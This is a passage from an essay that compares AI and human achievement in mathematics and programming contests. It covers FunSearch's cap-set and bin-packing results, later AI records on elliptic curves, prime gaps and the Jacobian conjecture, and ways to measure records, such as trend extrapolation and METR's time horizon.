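FunSearch's results also seem to conflict with those of Gideoni and colleagues. Without evolution, when the model saw only the original prompt, FunSearch never completed the admissible set I(15,10), whereas random sampling in 2026 did nearly as well as ShinkaEvolve. The problems differ, so the results are not directly comparable. But one likely reason for the difference is that Codey, the 2023 model, rarely wrote a good program outright, while Gemini 2.5 Pro often does, which leaves less for evolution to add.

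The FunSearch team also compared their system with a conventional solver. Tyrrell had found his list of 330 recipes with a SAT solver, so the team gave a leading solver the same type of problem at five sizes. For each size, they ran 1,024 copies in parallel for at least 50 hours each, or more than 51,000 hours in total. They also tried adding the conditions that Tyrrell had worked out from smaller cases and what he called "educated guesswork".

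| Recipes in a full list | 126 | 210 | 330 | 792 | 3,003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver alone | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Solver with Tyrrell's conditions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| FunSearch alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| FunSearch with the symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

FunSearch without any special conditions went further than the solver did with Tyrrell's conditions. The solver had plenty of computing power, so this is good evidence that computing power alone doesn't explain the record. Both methods reached larger lists with help, which is more evidence that the formulation is important. The comparison would be fairer if the team had also given the solver the symmetry, which shrinks the problem enormously, but they report no such test.

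### Dean and Naibo's argument

The philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024) make a more general case in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*. They compare FunSearch's cap sets with two earlier computer results. In the 1990s William McCune's program settled the Robbins problem, which asks whether three short equations are enough to define the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The program found a 13-line derivation after eight days of computing. In 2016 a SAT solver showed that if each number from 1 to 7,825 is given one of two colours, some *a*, *b* and *c* of the same colour always satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². That proof took up more than 200 terabytes.

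Dean and Naibo argue that all three results have two things in common. The method was a refined form of brute force, in which a program generated candidates and tested them until one worked. Each result was also a logically simple statement that some object exists, and a computer can check whether a given object is the right one.

"There is a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions" is a statement of this kind. In principle a program could settle it by checking every set of points, although there are more than 10¹⁹⁷⁵ of them. A single counterexample would refute Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but no number of examples can prove it. The twin prime conjecture says that beyond any number there is another pair of primes that differ by 2, and a single example can neither prove nor refute that. Dean and Naibo point out that many famous open problems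 are of these harder kinds. In 2024 they expected AI's influence on mathematics to remain "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

They also doubt that FunSearch's language model understood anything about cap sets, since its training had no particular connection with the subject.

FunSearch tried about 2.5 million programs when there were more than 10¹⁹⁷⁵ possible sets, so "brute force" is a strange name for its search. Something must have steered it towards the good ones. Dean and Naibo notice this problem but leave it open. Romera-Paredes and colleagues had suggested that FunSearch does well because it favours short programs, but Dean and Naibo object that a program that goes through every set is short too. FunSearch's 30-second time limit seems to answer this objection, because the exhaustive program would never have produced a score. The programs that FunSearch kept were both short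 and fast, and such a program has to exploit some regularity in the problem.

How simple a statement is also depends on what mathematicians have already proved. FunSearch's bound of 2.2202 is a claim about cap sets in every sufficiently high dimension, and no search could check them all one at a time. Edel and Tyrrell had proved that a single finite list of recipes would be enough to prove such a bound, and FunSearch found the list. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes the same strategy in computer science, where AlphaEvolve finds a finite structure and a proof extends it to a statement about all cases. Search can therefore help establish some universal statements, but only after someone has proved a theorem that reduces them to finding a finite object.

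Dean and Naibo themselves mention a bigger exception. "There is a proof of Goldbach's conjecture" is a claim that some object exists, and a computer can check a formal proof. So in principle, a search could find a proof of any provable theorem, using a proof checker as the evaluator. They thought this would matter little in practice, because the systems of the time seemed to have so much difficulty proving harder statements.

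### Agents that also prove theorems

By August 2026 some agents were choosing their own research directions as well as producing mathematical objects. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes the Station, a simulated research community, usually of six agents running on different models. The agents run experiments, publish papers for one another and build on what they read. In the August study they worked on 12 construction problems from AlphaEvolve's catalogue and two others, and got new results on five.

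Some of these results do more than improve a number. One is an infinite family of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. Covering the whole family requires a proof, because an evaluator can only check individual members. In Erdős's minimum overlap problem, AlphaEvolve's constructions give upper bounds, while the Station's agents improved the lower bound, which applies to every possible construction. The agents also found exact versions of the 604-ball kissing arrangement and proved theorems about its structure.

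The theorems explain why an arrangement works, so they are evidence of ability that a bare record doesn't provide. They are weaker evidence about how the agents found the arrangement. EinsteinArena's agents had already reached 604 balls by June, and a theorem proved after a search does not show that understanding guided the search.

*SqueezeBench* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It has ten problems with twenty bounds to improve, and accepts a new bound only with a proof in Lean. Agents improved all twenty starting values. They had 82 submissions accepted in the first 19 hours, and newer models added another 60. Nearly all the accepted proofs were general arguments, such as algebraic constructions or ways of combining smaller objects. Few simply gave an object for the computer to check. The agents could search the literature, so some of the arguments may not be new, but general reasoning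 seems to have been more productive on these problems than searching for individual objects.

### Constructions by general-purpose models

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart.

Square grids contain many pairs of points at distance 1. In a grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1. If the grid shrinks until the old distance 5 becomes 1, each point far enough from the edge has 12, because 3² + 4² = 5² allows eight slanted steps as well as the four straight ones. With √65 in place of 5, there are 16. Larger grids allow distances with still more steps, but the number of pairs per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that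 no arrangement could do essentially better. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of pairs per point grows like a fixed power of *n*.

FunSearch could not have found this disproof by raising a score. A computer can count the unit distances in any one set of points, but no single count can refute the conjecture, because the conjecture is about how the count grows as the sets get larger without limit. The model had to produce a whole family of sets and an argument that covers all of them.

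Mathematicians treated the result differently from earlier AI records. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), the Fields medallist Tim Gowers calls it a milestone in AI mathematics, and Daniel Litt calls it the first result an AI produced autonomously that he finds "exciting in itself". OpenAI lists five papers by mathematicians that followed from it, including one that disproves another well-known conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

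The Jacobian conjecture is an even better test of Dean and Naibo's argument. It concerns maps given by polynomials, such as the one that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches areas or volumes near each point. For this map the determinant is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, which sends (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*), undoes it. The conjecture was that polynomials can undo any polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere.

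By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

In Dean and Naibo's terms, this is a simple statement, because it is about whether a certain map exists, and a computer can check the map. But three polynomials in three variables, of degree up to 7, have 360 coefficients in total, so there are about 10¹⁷² candidate maps even if each coefficient can only be −1, 0 or 1.

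The cap set problem has far more candidates than that, but a search can make gradual progress on it because an evaluator can score a cap set of 500 points above one of 490. A map that isn't a counterexample probably gives much less indication of how close it is to one. So the logical form of a statement shows whether a search could succeed in principle, but it reveals very little about whether one would succeed in practice.

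AI has also proved statements that no example can settle. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, gives new upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill space in high dimensions. It also gives the largest possible volume, in every dimension, of a convex shape whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates.

Dean and Naibo's description still fits FunSearch fairly well, but not these newer proofs. Human mathematicians also try out arguments and discard the ones that fail, so if generating proofs and testing them in Lean counts as brute force, the term no longer separates search from skill. It is more useful to ask how many attempts a system needs, and that number seems to have fallen sharply. FunSearch's I(15,10) took two million programs. OpenAI puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000,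 or $200 each, which could not have paid for millions of full-length proofs from a leading model.

But OpenAI chose which ten results to publish, and the $2,000 may not cover problems on which the model failed. The Google DeepMind study of formal proof search does report its number of attempts. Its more elaborate system tried 353 Erdős problems and solved 9, including two that had been open for 56 years. Each attempt cost a few hundred dollars. If the cost was $300, the team spent nearly $12,000 per problem solved.

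## Where people and AI are scored on the same task

Programming contests come closest to providing the distribution of human skill that mathematical records lack. In an optimization contest, hundreds of people start on the same problem at the same time, and each program gets a score that someone can nearly always improve a little, much as someone might find a cap set with one more point. The organisers publish the whole ranking, including the bad results, so readers can see where an AI falls among all the entrants. This is far more informative than knowing that it beat one record holder.

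### Optimization contests

In 2024 a Google DeepMind team tried FunSearch on old problems from Hash Code, Google's former contest for teams of programmers. A person wrote the backbone, a program that builds a solution step by step, and FunSearch rewrote only the function that ranks the possible next steps, as with the skeleton and priority function for cap sets. The resulting programs would have placed in the top 1% in every earlier online qualifying round and would have beaten the best team in several contests. The method also did well on a variant of a recent problem from the Japanese contest site AtCoder.

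Those placings somewhat overstate FunSearch's performance, because they compare a programmer and FunSearch, working without a time limit, to teams that had about four hours. The gain over the backbone's own score is a fairer measure of what FunSearch added, but it compares FunSearch with one person's program rather than with a large group of competitors.

AI systems have since entered live contests. AtCoder's heuristic contests attract around 1,000 programmers and last from four hours to two weeks. On December 14, 2025, ALE-Agent, an agent from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, won a four-hour contest against 804 people. Entrants had to plan a factory that could make apples, machines that make apples, machines that make those machines, and so on. ALE-Agent wrote many programs in parallel, summarised what had worked and used the summary in the next round. It called two leading language models 4,773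 times, or about 20 times a minute, and the run cost about $1,300.

Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, had expected language models to find it hard because it seemed to need insight from small experiments. He found no such insight in the agent's logs, and he thought people were still better at that part of the task. The agent had won with a huge number of trials and a clever form of simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck. The question of ability versus search therefore applies to contests too, but here the human entrants had the same four hours and could run any search they could write.

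ALE-Agent's win is also the best of several results, since it had entered earlier contests without winning any. Its rating after the victory was 2592, which would put it 66th among active users. By comparison, AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* (2026) lists a rating of 3281 for eijirou, who qualified for the 2026 world finals.

OpenAI entered the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals in two successive years. In July 2025 its model competed on its own for ten hours under the same rules as the human contestants, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. It led for most of that time, but Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it near the end and won by about 9.5%, based on the scores in GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025).

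For 2026, the organisers picked a problem they thought would suit people and spread the contest over two days. The rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) barred submissions between 10 pm and 8 am. OpenAI's agent still won, by a margin that Psyho called a demolition in Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

| Contest | Time allowed | Human entrants | AI's place |
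|---|---|---|---|
| World finals, heuristic, July 2025 | 10 hours | 12 | Second |
| Heuristic Contest 058, December 2025 | 4 hours | 804 | First |
| World finals, heuristic, July 2026 | 2 days | Qualified finalists | First |
| World finals, algorithm, July 2026 | 7 hours | 12 | First |

AI therefore left the human range in heuristic contests sometime between the two July finals. The December win doesn't narrow that down, because the winning agent still had 65 people rated above it and so hadn't passed the best human. Deep Blue's match against Kasparov raised the same difficulty in chess. The date when AI first reached the human range is missing, as it was for many older tasks, because companies tend to enter live contests only once their systems are already good.

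### Dating a crossing at the programming olympiad

Some AI results lower in the human range come from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a yearly programming contest for school students. Its problems are less like record problems because they have exact answers, but a program that solves part of a problem earns partial credit.

Raw scores are no use for following AI from year to year, because the problems change. A gold medal took 438.3 points out of 600 in 2025 and only 361.12 in 2026. An entrant's standing among the contestants is a better common scale, and it gives three measurements:

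- In 2024 OpenAI's system was in the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a bronze medal.
- In 2025 OpenAI's system came sixth, behind five of the 330 students. Both of these placings are in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).
- In 2026 a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4, ahead of the best student's 498.27. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, reports that it had the same time, internet access and number of submissions as the students.

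The 49th percentile is just below the median, so AI probably passed the median contestant soon after the 2024 contest. It passed the best contestant between the 2025 and 2026 contests, so going from the middle to the top took between one and two years.

That covers only part of the human range. Even the weakest students at the olympiad have qualified for a national team, so it leaves out everyone from beginners up to that level. It also leaves out the best adults, since the contestants are teenagers. The best adults competed in AtCoder's algorithm final in July 2026, where OpenAI's system scored 8,300 points and the runner-up scored 4,300. The system solved all five problems, including two that none of the finalists solved. AI therefore passed the best adults a few weeks before it outscored the best teenager. This odd order arose because the olympiad is held only once a year.

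Ginsburg also shows how much a placing can depend on computing. On the 2025 problems, a smaller model from the same project scored 291 after training, well below the gold threshold. The same model scored 468, above the threshold, with a procedure that let it test its programs, revise them and try again.

### From contests to problems with no deadline

Timed contests favour whoever works faster. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees AtCoder's heuristic contests, told Sakana AI that ALE-Agent had done especially well in the short ones. In the 2025 final, a person caught up with OpenAI's model only late in the ten hours. After the 2026 final, Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the AI's score, though he stressed how uncertain this was. People working on an open problem have already had that extra time, and often decades. A system could therefore win a two-day contest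 easily and still fall short of a record that the same finalists had worked on for a month.

However, a record can be decades old without much work behind it. The 804 people in the December contest put in up to 3,216 hours in total, nearly two years of full-time work for one person. Many of the Ramsey or kissing number records probably took less. The comparison is inexact because contestants work separately and from scratch, while mathematicians build on each other's papers. But beating 804 rested, motivated people on a new problem could easily be harder than beating a record that only three people have ever tried to improve.

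Contests also make an AI system's failures public. ALE-Agent's AtCoder profile shows its weaker results as well as its win, whereas nobody outside a company knows how many open problems its system tried and failed to solve.

Contests are good evidence that, given a new problem and a few hours or days, AI can write a better search program than almost anyone. Writing such programs is a large part of what AlphaEvolve does when it sets a record. Contests are much weaker evidence about problems where progress needs a new theorem, like those Edel and Lu proved for cap sets, because contest problems don't require one.

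These rankings may not keep providing human scores to compare with AI. In ISUCON, a Japanese contest in which teams get eight hours to speed up a slow web application, many entrants now leave the work to AI. pirosiki (2026), in *ISUCON2026に参加して学生2位でした*, describes a team of two who planned not to read or write any code themselves and came 36th overall, second among the students. According to laiso (2026), in *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい*, the winner spent more than three months building and testing the software around an agent, then let it run unattended for the full eight hours. The top and middle of such a ranking no longer show what people can do alone. One alternative is to test new systems on old contests. *Beyond Pass/Fail* presents ALE-Bench, a benchmark of 40 past AtCoder heuristic problems, most of whose human scores date from before AI could help much. However, a new model may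 have seen discussions of the old problems in its training data.

### Elliptic curves of high rank

Like some other open problems, the search for elliptic curves of high rank has no deadline and only a handful of participants, whose names recur in the list of records.

An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. Mathematicians look for its rational points, the solutions in which *x* and *y* are both fractions or whole numbers. One is (3, 5), since 25 = 27 − 2. The line that just touches the curve at (3, 5) has a slope of 2.7 and meets the curve again at (1.29, 0.383), which is also a rational point. Drawing more lines through known points, and flipping points across the horizontal axis, gives infinitely many others. Every rational point on this curve comes from (3, 5) in this way, so the curve has rank 1. A curve of rank 2 needs two independent starting points, and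 a curve of rank 3 needs three.

Proving that a curve has rank at least 30 requires exhibiting 30 independent points. A computer can check them quickly, so this is a construction problem like the cap set problem. High ranks are very rare. One standard catalogue has hundreds of thousands of curves of rank 2 and just 19 of rank 5, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* notes.

| Date | Rank at least | Found by |
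|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 28 | Elkies |
| August 2024 | 29 | Elkies and Klagsbrun |
| August 20, 2026 | 30 | Claude, Alpöge and Howell |
| August 23, 2026 | 31 | Claude, Alpöge and Howell |
| By October 17, 2026 | 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li |

The record rank of an elliptic curve took 18 years to rise from 28 to 29, but only three and a half days to rise from 30 to 31, going by the submission times for *curve #273* and *curve #302* on the Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard. In a sense, AI overtook the best mathematicians, but the two people using it already knew the field well. According to Bischoff, in *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Ava Howell, an engineer, used an unreleased version of Claude and a fairly simple prompt.

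But the method dates from 2006, when Noam Elkies found a surface that can be sliced into infinitely many elliptic curves, almost all of which have at least 17 independent points. The search goes through these slices for one with many more. The 2024 curve came from the same surface, and the Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve* (2024) reports that it had 12 extra points. All of the newer records also use Elkies's technique. Andrej Dujella, who keeps a history of the records, told Quanta Magazine that AI is now "a real participant in the search" but that a human built the geometric object behind it.

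Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* had listed rank 30 as a challenge in the hope that an AI would need a useful new idea to reach it. There is little sign that reaching it took such an idea. Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the rank-32 curves, had half expected a new record every week, as would happen if someone had a secret method for finding ever higher ranks, but the record has stood at 32 since October, after Samuel Li and others searched roughly 10¹⁹ curves. They and others have found thousands of curves of rank 30 and 31 with the help of AI, which suggests that the old record of 29 was well within reach of Elkies's technique once people could search on that scale.

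There are also very few rivals. Elkies had a part in three of the five records in the table, including the latest. The 18-year gap is partly due to how seldom he and a few colleagues returned to the problem, and it doesn't show how a typical number theorist would have done with the same surface and computers.

Both sides of the contest for the rank record are now people working with AI. theHigherGeometer (2026), a pseudonymous poster who follows mathematics news, announced the rank-32 curve on October 17 and described Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li as having the record "again", which sounds as if people had retaken the lead from AI. But Quanta Magazine counts Li, a microchip engineer who does number theory in his spare time, among the main figures in the AI-assisted search. Since August, Li has also found several other surfaces as fruitful as Elkies's, which is arguably a bigger contribution than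 another unit of rank.

Nobody knows whether the rank of an elliptic curve has an upper limit. MathWorld cites a heuristic argument from 2019 that only finitely many curves have a rank above 21. If that is right, there is a maximum rank, and the recently found curves are among those finitely many exceptions.

### The race over prime gaps

A person and several AI systems worked on the prime gap record within weeks of each other. The record is the smallest number for which mathematicians have proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most that number. The twin prime conjecture, which is still unproved, says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. Yitang Zhang proved the first such bound, 70 million, in 2013. James Maynard lowered it to 600, and in 2014 a large online collaboration called Polymath reached 246.

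Since Maynard, the proofs have worked with lists of numbers such as 0, 2, 6. Adding 5 to each number gives 5, 7, 11, and adding 11 gives 11, 13, 17, all of which are prime. The list 0, 2, 4 is useless for this, because one of any three numbers spaced that way is a multiple of 3. If a list has no such obstruction and is long enough, the method proves that infinitely many shifts of it contain at least two primes. Those two primes can't be further apart than the width of the list, so researchers try to make the method work for shorter lists. The narrowest usable list of 105 numbers is 600 wide, and the narrowest of 50 is 246 wide.

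| Bound | Length of the matching list | Who | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 246 | 50 | Polymath | 2014 |
| 240 | 49 | Stadlmann | August 31, 2026 |
| 212 | 45 | Axiom Math's AI | September 3, 2026 |
| 188 | 41 | Anthropic's AI | September 3, 2026 |
| 186 | 40 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 |

Julia Stadlmann lowered the bound to 240 without AI in *Bounded gaps between primes* (2026), after twelve years without progress. 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录* (2026) reports that Axiom's system extended her ideas to reach 212 three days later, and that OpenAI published 186 hours after that.

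Stadlmann shortened the list by one and Axiom shortened it by four. These counts badly understate Stadlmann's share of the credit, because Axiom's result depended on her technique. theHigherGeometer thought her improvement was small because the technique was the real novelty, and perhaps because she was in a hurry. A rumour that an AI company was holding back a better bound had circulated since at least August 22.

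The rumour seems to have been right. OpenAI's Weijie Su told the journalist 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186*, that he had first used an internal version of GPT-6 Astra to lower the bound from 246 to 240 on August 15, more than two weeks before Stadlmann's paper came out. The model had therefore reached 240 while she was still preparing or checking her own proof, although the published dates make it look as though she set a record and AI then overtook her. When companies choose when to release results, publication dates can make a crossing look weeks later than it was, or put the human and AI results in the wrong order.

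Su also said that going from 188 to 186 took more work than everything before it, although it shortened the list by only one. He didn't consider 186 a major breakthrough, because it extends methods that mathematicians already had, and he expected others to beat it soon. Even under a strong unproved assumption, those methods get no lower than 6. AI a beat the best published human bound by a wide numerical margin, on a problem that many strong mathematicians had cared about. That is better evidence of a crossing than the eleven-dimensional kissing number. But there are only two human bounds since 2014 to compare it with, 246 and 240, and Polymath's 246 was the work of a whole group.

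### When the rival is a program

In applied problems, AI often competes against a program that people wrote earlier. Andrew Healey, a programmer, used Claude to write a solver for Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver* (Healey, 2026) compares it with five published solvers. With a limit of ten minutes per level, it solved ten more of 3,272 test levels than the best of them, and 18 more of another 10,043. The project had no deadline and took 14 days, about 430 helper agents and 15,000 hours of processor time. The five rivals provide a short scale for comparison, though all of them are programs. Healey counts 24 levels that no solver had managed before, but human players may well have solved them years ago.

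FunSearch's other well-known result, in online bin packing, was compared with just the two standard rules, first-fit and best-fit. In this problem, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a rule must put each into a bin immediately, without knowing what comes next or moving anything later. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. First-fit uses the first bin with enough room, and best-fit uses the bin that will have the least room left.

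Suppose each bin holds 10 and the items are 6, 5, 3, 4 and 2. The 6 and the 5 need separate bins. Both standard rules put the 3 with the 6, leaving a gap of 1. The 4 then has to go with the 5, leaving another gap of 1, and the 2 needs a third bin. FunSearch found a rule that usually avoids small gaps. It puts an item in the fullest bin only if the item fits almost exactly, and otherwise tends to use a bin that will have more room left. A rule like that puts the 3 with the 5, the 4 with the 6, and the 2 with the 5 and the 3, so two bins are enough.

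Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum:

| Test set | First-fit | Best-fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 items | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| 1,000 items | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| 5,000 items, different sizes | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| 100,000 items, different sizes | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The last row is a big improvement and leaves little room for more, since the scale ends at zero. But first-fit and best-fit are textbook rules, designed to be simple and to work on any mixture of sizes, while FunSearch tuned its rules on sample items like the ones in the tests. The table doesn't include the fair human comparison, which would be a specialist who had seen the same samples and had a week to write a rule for them. On the largest set, FunSearch would be ahead of such specialists if they typically got to 0.5%, but only level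 with many of them if many got to 0.03%. A single expert-written rule is one point on the scale, so it can't show how much human results vary.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result at Google is on a harder version of the same problem. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns jobs to machines, and each job needs both processor cores and memory. If a machine runs out of memory first, its remaining cores can't be used. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing the machine. If a job would take a fraction *c* of a machine's free cores and a fraction *m* of its free memory, the machine's score is *c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*, and the job goes to the machine with the lowest score. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when the fractions are equal, so the formula favours machines that will run out of cores and memory at about the same time.

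For a job that needs 2 cores and 8 gigabytes of memory, a machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free scores ½ + ½ + 1 + 1 = 3. A machine with 4 cores and 8 gigabytes free scores ½ + 1 + ½ + 2 = 4. The job goes to the first machine because its score is lower. On the second, the job would use all the free memory and leave two cores that no other job could use.

Novikov and colleagues report that this rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. That is worth a great deal, but mostly because Google has so many machines. An equally skillful rule that recovered 0.7% at a firm with 100 machines would free less than one of them. The new rule's only rival was the one Borg had been using, which engineers may have stopped improving once it was good enough.

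The same paper has other results from inside Google. AlphaEvolve sped up a core calculation in training Gemini models by an average of 23% compared with settings designed by experts, which cut total training time by 1%. It also removed unnecessary parts from a circuit for Google's AI chips, though the standard design software independently found the same simplification at a later stage. Novikov and colleagues add that optimizing the Gemini calculation took days, where engineers used to need months.

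## Measuring a record without a distribution of people

Most mathematical records don't come from a contest or ranking, so people can't judge their size against the scores of a crowd. They have to use other comparisons, such as the speed of earlier progress, the distance to a proven limit, the time a person would need, the age of the old record or the opinion of experts. These comparisons often give different results for the same record because each relies on a different assumption.

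### Years of earlier progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures sudden jumps in technology by how many years ahead of schedule they came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. That rise of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old pace. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a bigger one large.

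FunSearch raised the lower bound on the growth constant from 2.2180 to 2.2202, a gain of 0.0022. From 2004 to 2022 the bound had risen by about 0.00063, so at that pace FunSearch's gain would have taken about 62 years. (Using bounds rounded to four decimal places gives 66 years.) About a year had passed since Tyrrell's result, which leaves a moderate discontinuity of 61 years. But the method does not require the trend to start in 2004.

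| Start of the trend | Average gain per year up to 2022 | FunSearch's gain in years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 0.0020 | 1 |
| 1994 | 0.00028 | 8 |
| 2004 | 0.000035 | 62 |

The difference between 8 and 62 comes from Edel's improvement in 2004. A trend that starts in 1994 includes his gain of 0.0073, which is more than 90% of the progress between 1994 and 2022. A trend that starts in 2004 excludes that gain and contains only Tyrrell's small improvement 18 years later. With the 1994 start, FunSearch's jump falls below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, so it doesn't count as a discontinuity.

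FunSearch looks even worse against a trend that ends in 2004. Extending the pace of the previous ten years would have given a bound of about 2.231 by 2023. FunSearch's 2.2202 was far behind that schedule, and so was the 2.2292 that Lu reached three years later.

The method assumes a reasonably steady trend, but the cap set bound has moved in a few steps, years apart, whenever one or two people had an idea. AI Impacts subjectively judges whether each past trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out. Of the 88 discontinuities of ten years or more that it found, only 20 passed. The result also depends on the shape of the assumed curve, as well as the starting date. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of the trend if the size of British warships was growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster.

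The method gives no usable answer if a record has not moved. The record for multiplying 4×4 matrices stood at 49 multiplications for 56 years, so the pace was zero and any improvement equals infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets aside a similar case, measures that start from zero. Its example is the number of Xootr scooters in the world, which presumably went from zero to one on the first day of production.

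AI can also pass the best people without a large jump in years of progress. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, though programs passed the best human player in that period. So even if 8 years is the right figure for FunSearch, it is not evidence that people were still ahead.

### Share of the remaining gap

Another way to size a record is to divide the gain by the distance that was left:

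(new record − old record) / (upper bound − old record)

For FunSearch this is 0.0022 / (2.7551 − 2.2180), or about 0.4%. For the kissing number in eleven dimensions, the same formula gives the earlier figures of 0.36% for AlphaEvolve's one extra ball and about 4% for the agents' next 11. Davis notes that mathematicians have sometimes got excited about much smaller percentage gains.

These percentages are hard to interpret when the upper bounds are far from the true values, because no construction could close the whole gap. Before Ellenberg and Gijswijt's proof, the upper bound on the growth constant was 3. Measured against that bound, the same gain by FunSearch would have closed only 0.28% of the gap.

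Later records limit how large a share of the true gap each system can have covered. Lu has proved that the growth constant is above 2.2292, so the true gap from Tyrrell's 2.2180 was at least 0.0112, and FunSearch covered at most a fifth of it. FunSearch's share is therefore between 0.4% and 20%. Arrangements of 604 balls exist, so by the same reasoning AlphaEvolve's extra ball covered between 0.36% and 8% of the true gap. Those ranges are too wide to be much use in judging the achievement.

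The formula has one advantage over counting years in that it can compare progress on the upper and lower bounds. Ellenberg and Gijswijt lowered the upper bound by 0.245 when the lower bound was 2.2174, which closed 31% of the gap. FunSearch's gain closed a far smaller share.

Even with the right endpoints, the share can be a poor guide to difficulty. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function determine how regularly the primes are spaced. All the zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they lie on its centre line. For more than a century, nobody could rule out zeros in any part of the strip except a narrowing sliver. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an OpenAI proof from autumn 2026 that rules out zeros in an eighth of the strip on each side, or a quarter in total. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026)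 recounts how Levent Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the whole hypothesis in November. Their proof cleared the other three quarters, apart from the centre line, about seven weeks after the first quarter, which had taken more than a century.

The formula also favors results that finish a problem. OpenEvolve closed the whole gap for three Zarankiewicz grids, at no more than $30 each. The rank of elliptic curves has no proven upper bound, so the formula can't measure what share of the gap a new record closes.

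### How long a person would need

The most natural scale may be human working time, since a task that takes a skilled person a year is usually harder than one that takes an hour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has built a widely used measure of this kind, called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the time people take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

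They paid professionals to do software tasks and took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If two people finish in two hours and eight hours, for example, the task counts as four hours long. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to the results. It amounts to this:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

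The method estimates how long a task takes people by averaging only the successful attempts, which on the longer tasks were 286 of 558. Every attempt at an open problem has failed so far, so there are no times to average. Record problems present a similar difficulty. Kwa and colleagues convert scores into a pass or a fail by setting a threshold at human level, but the threshold for beating a record is above any score a person has reached, so no human attempt so far would pass.

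The time a problem takes also depends heavily on who works on it. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on problems from their own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. Similarly, an open problem might take one year for a person with the right background and ten years for another good mathematician.

When people can't be timed on a task, someone has to estimate how long it would take them. Kwa and colleagues made these estimates themselves for 21 of their tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* has a collection of open problems whose solutions a computer can check, and the mathematicians who contribute a problem estimate how long the person most capable of solving it would need to work on it full time to have a 50% chance of success. For the first 14 problems, the estimates ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. The contributors stressed that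 their estimates were quite possibly "no better than noise", though Epoch AI thinks such a wide range carries at least a little information.

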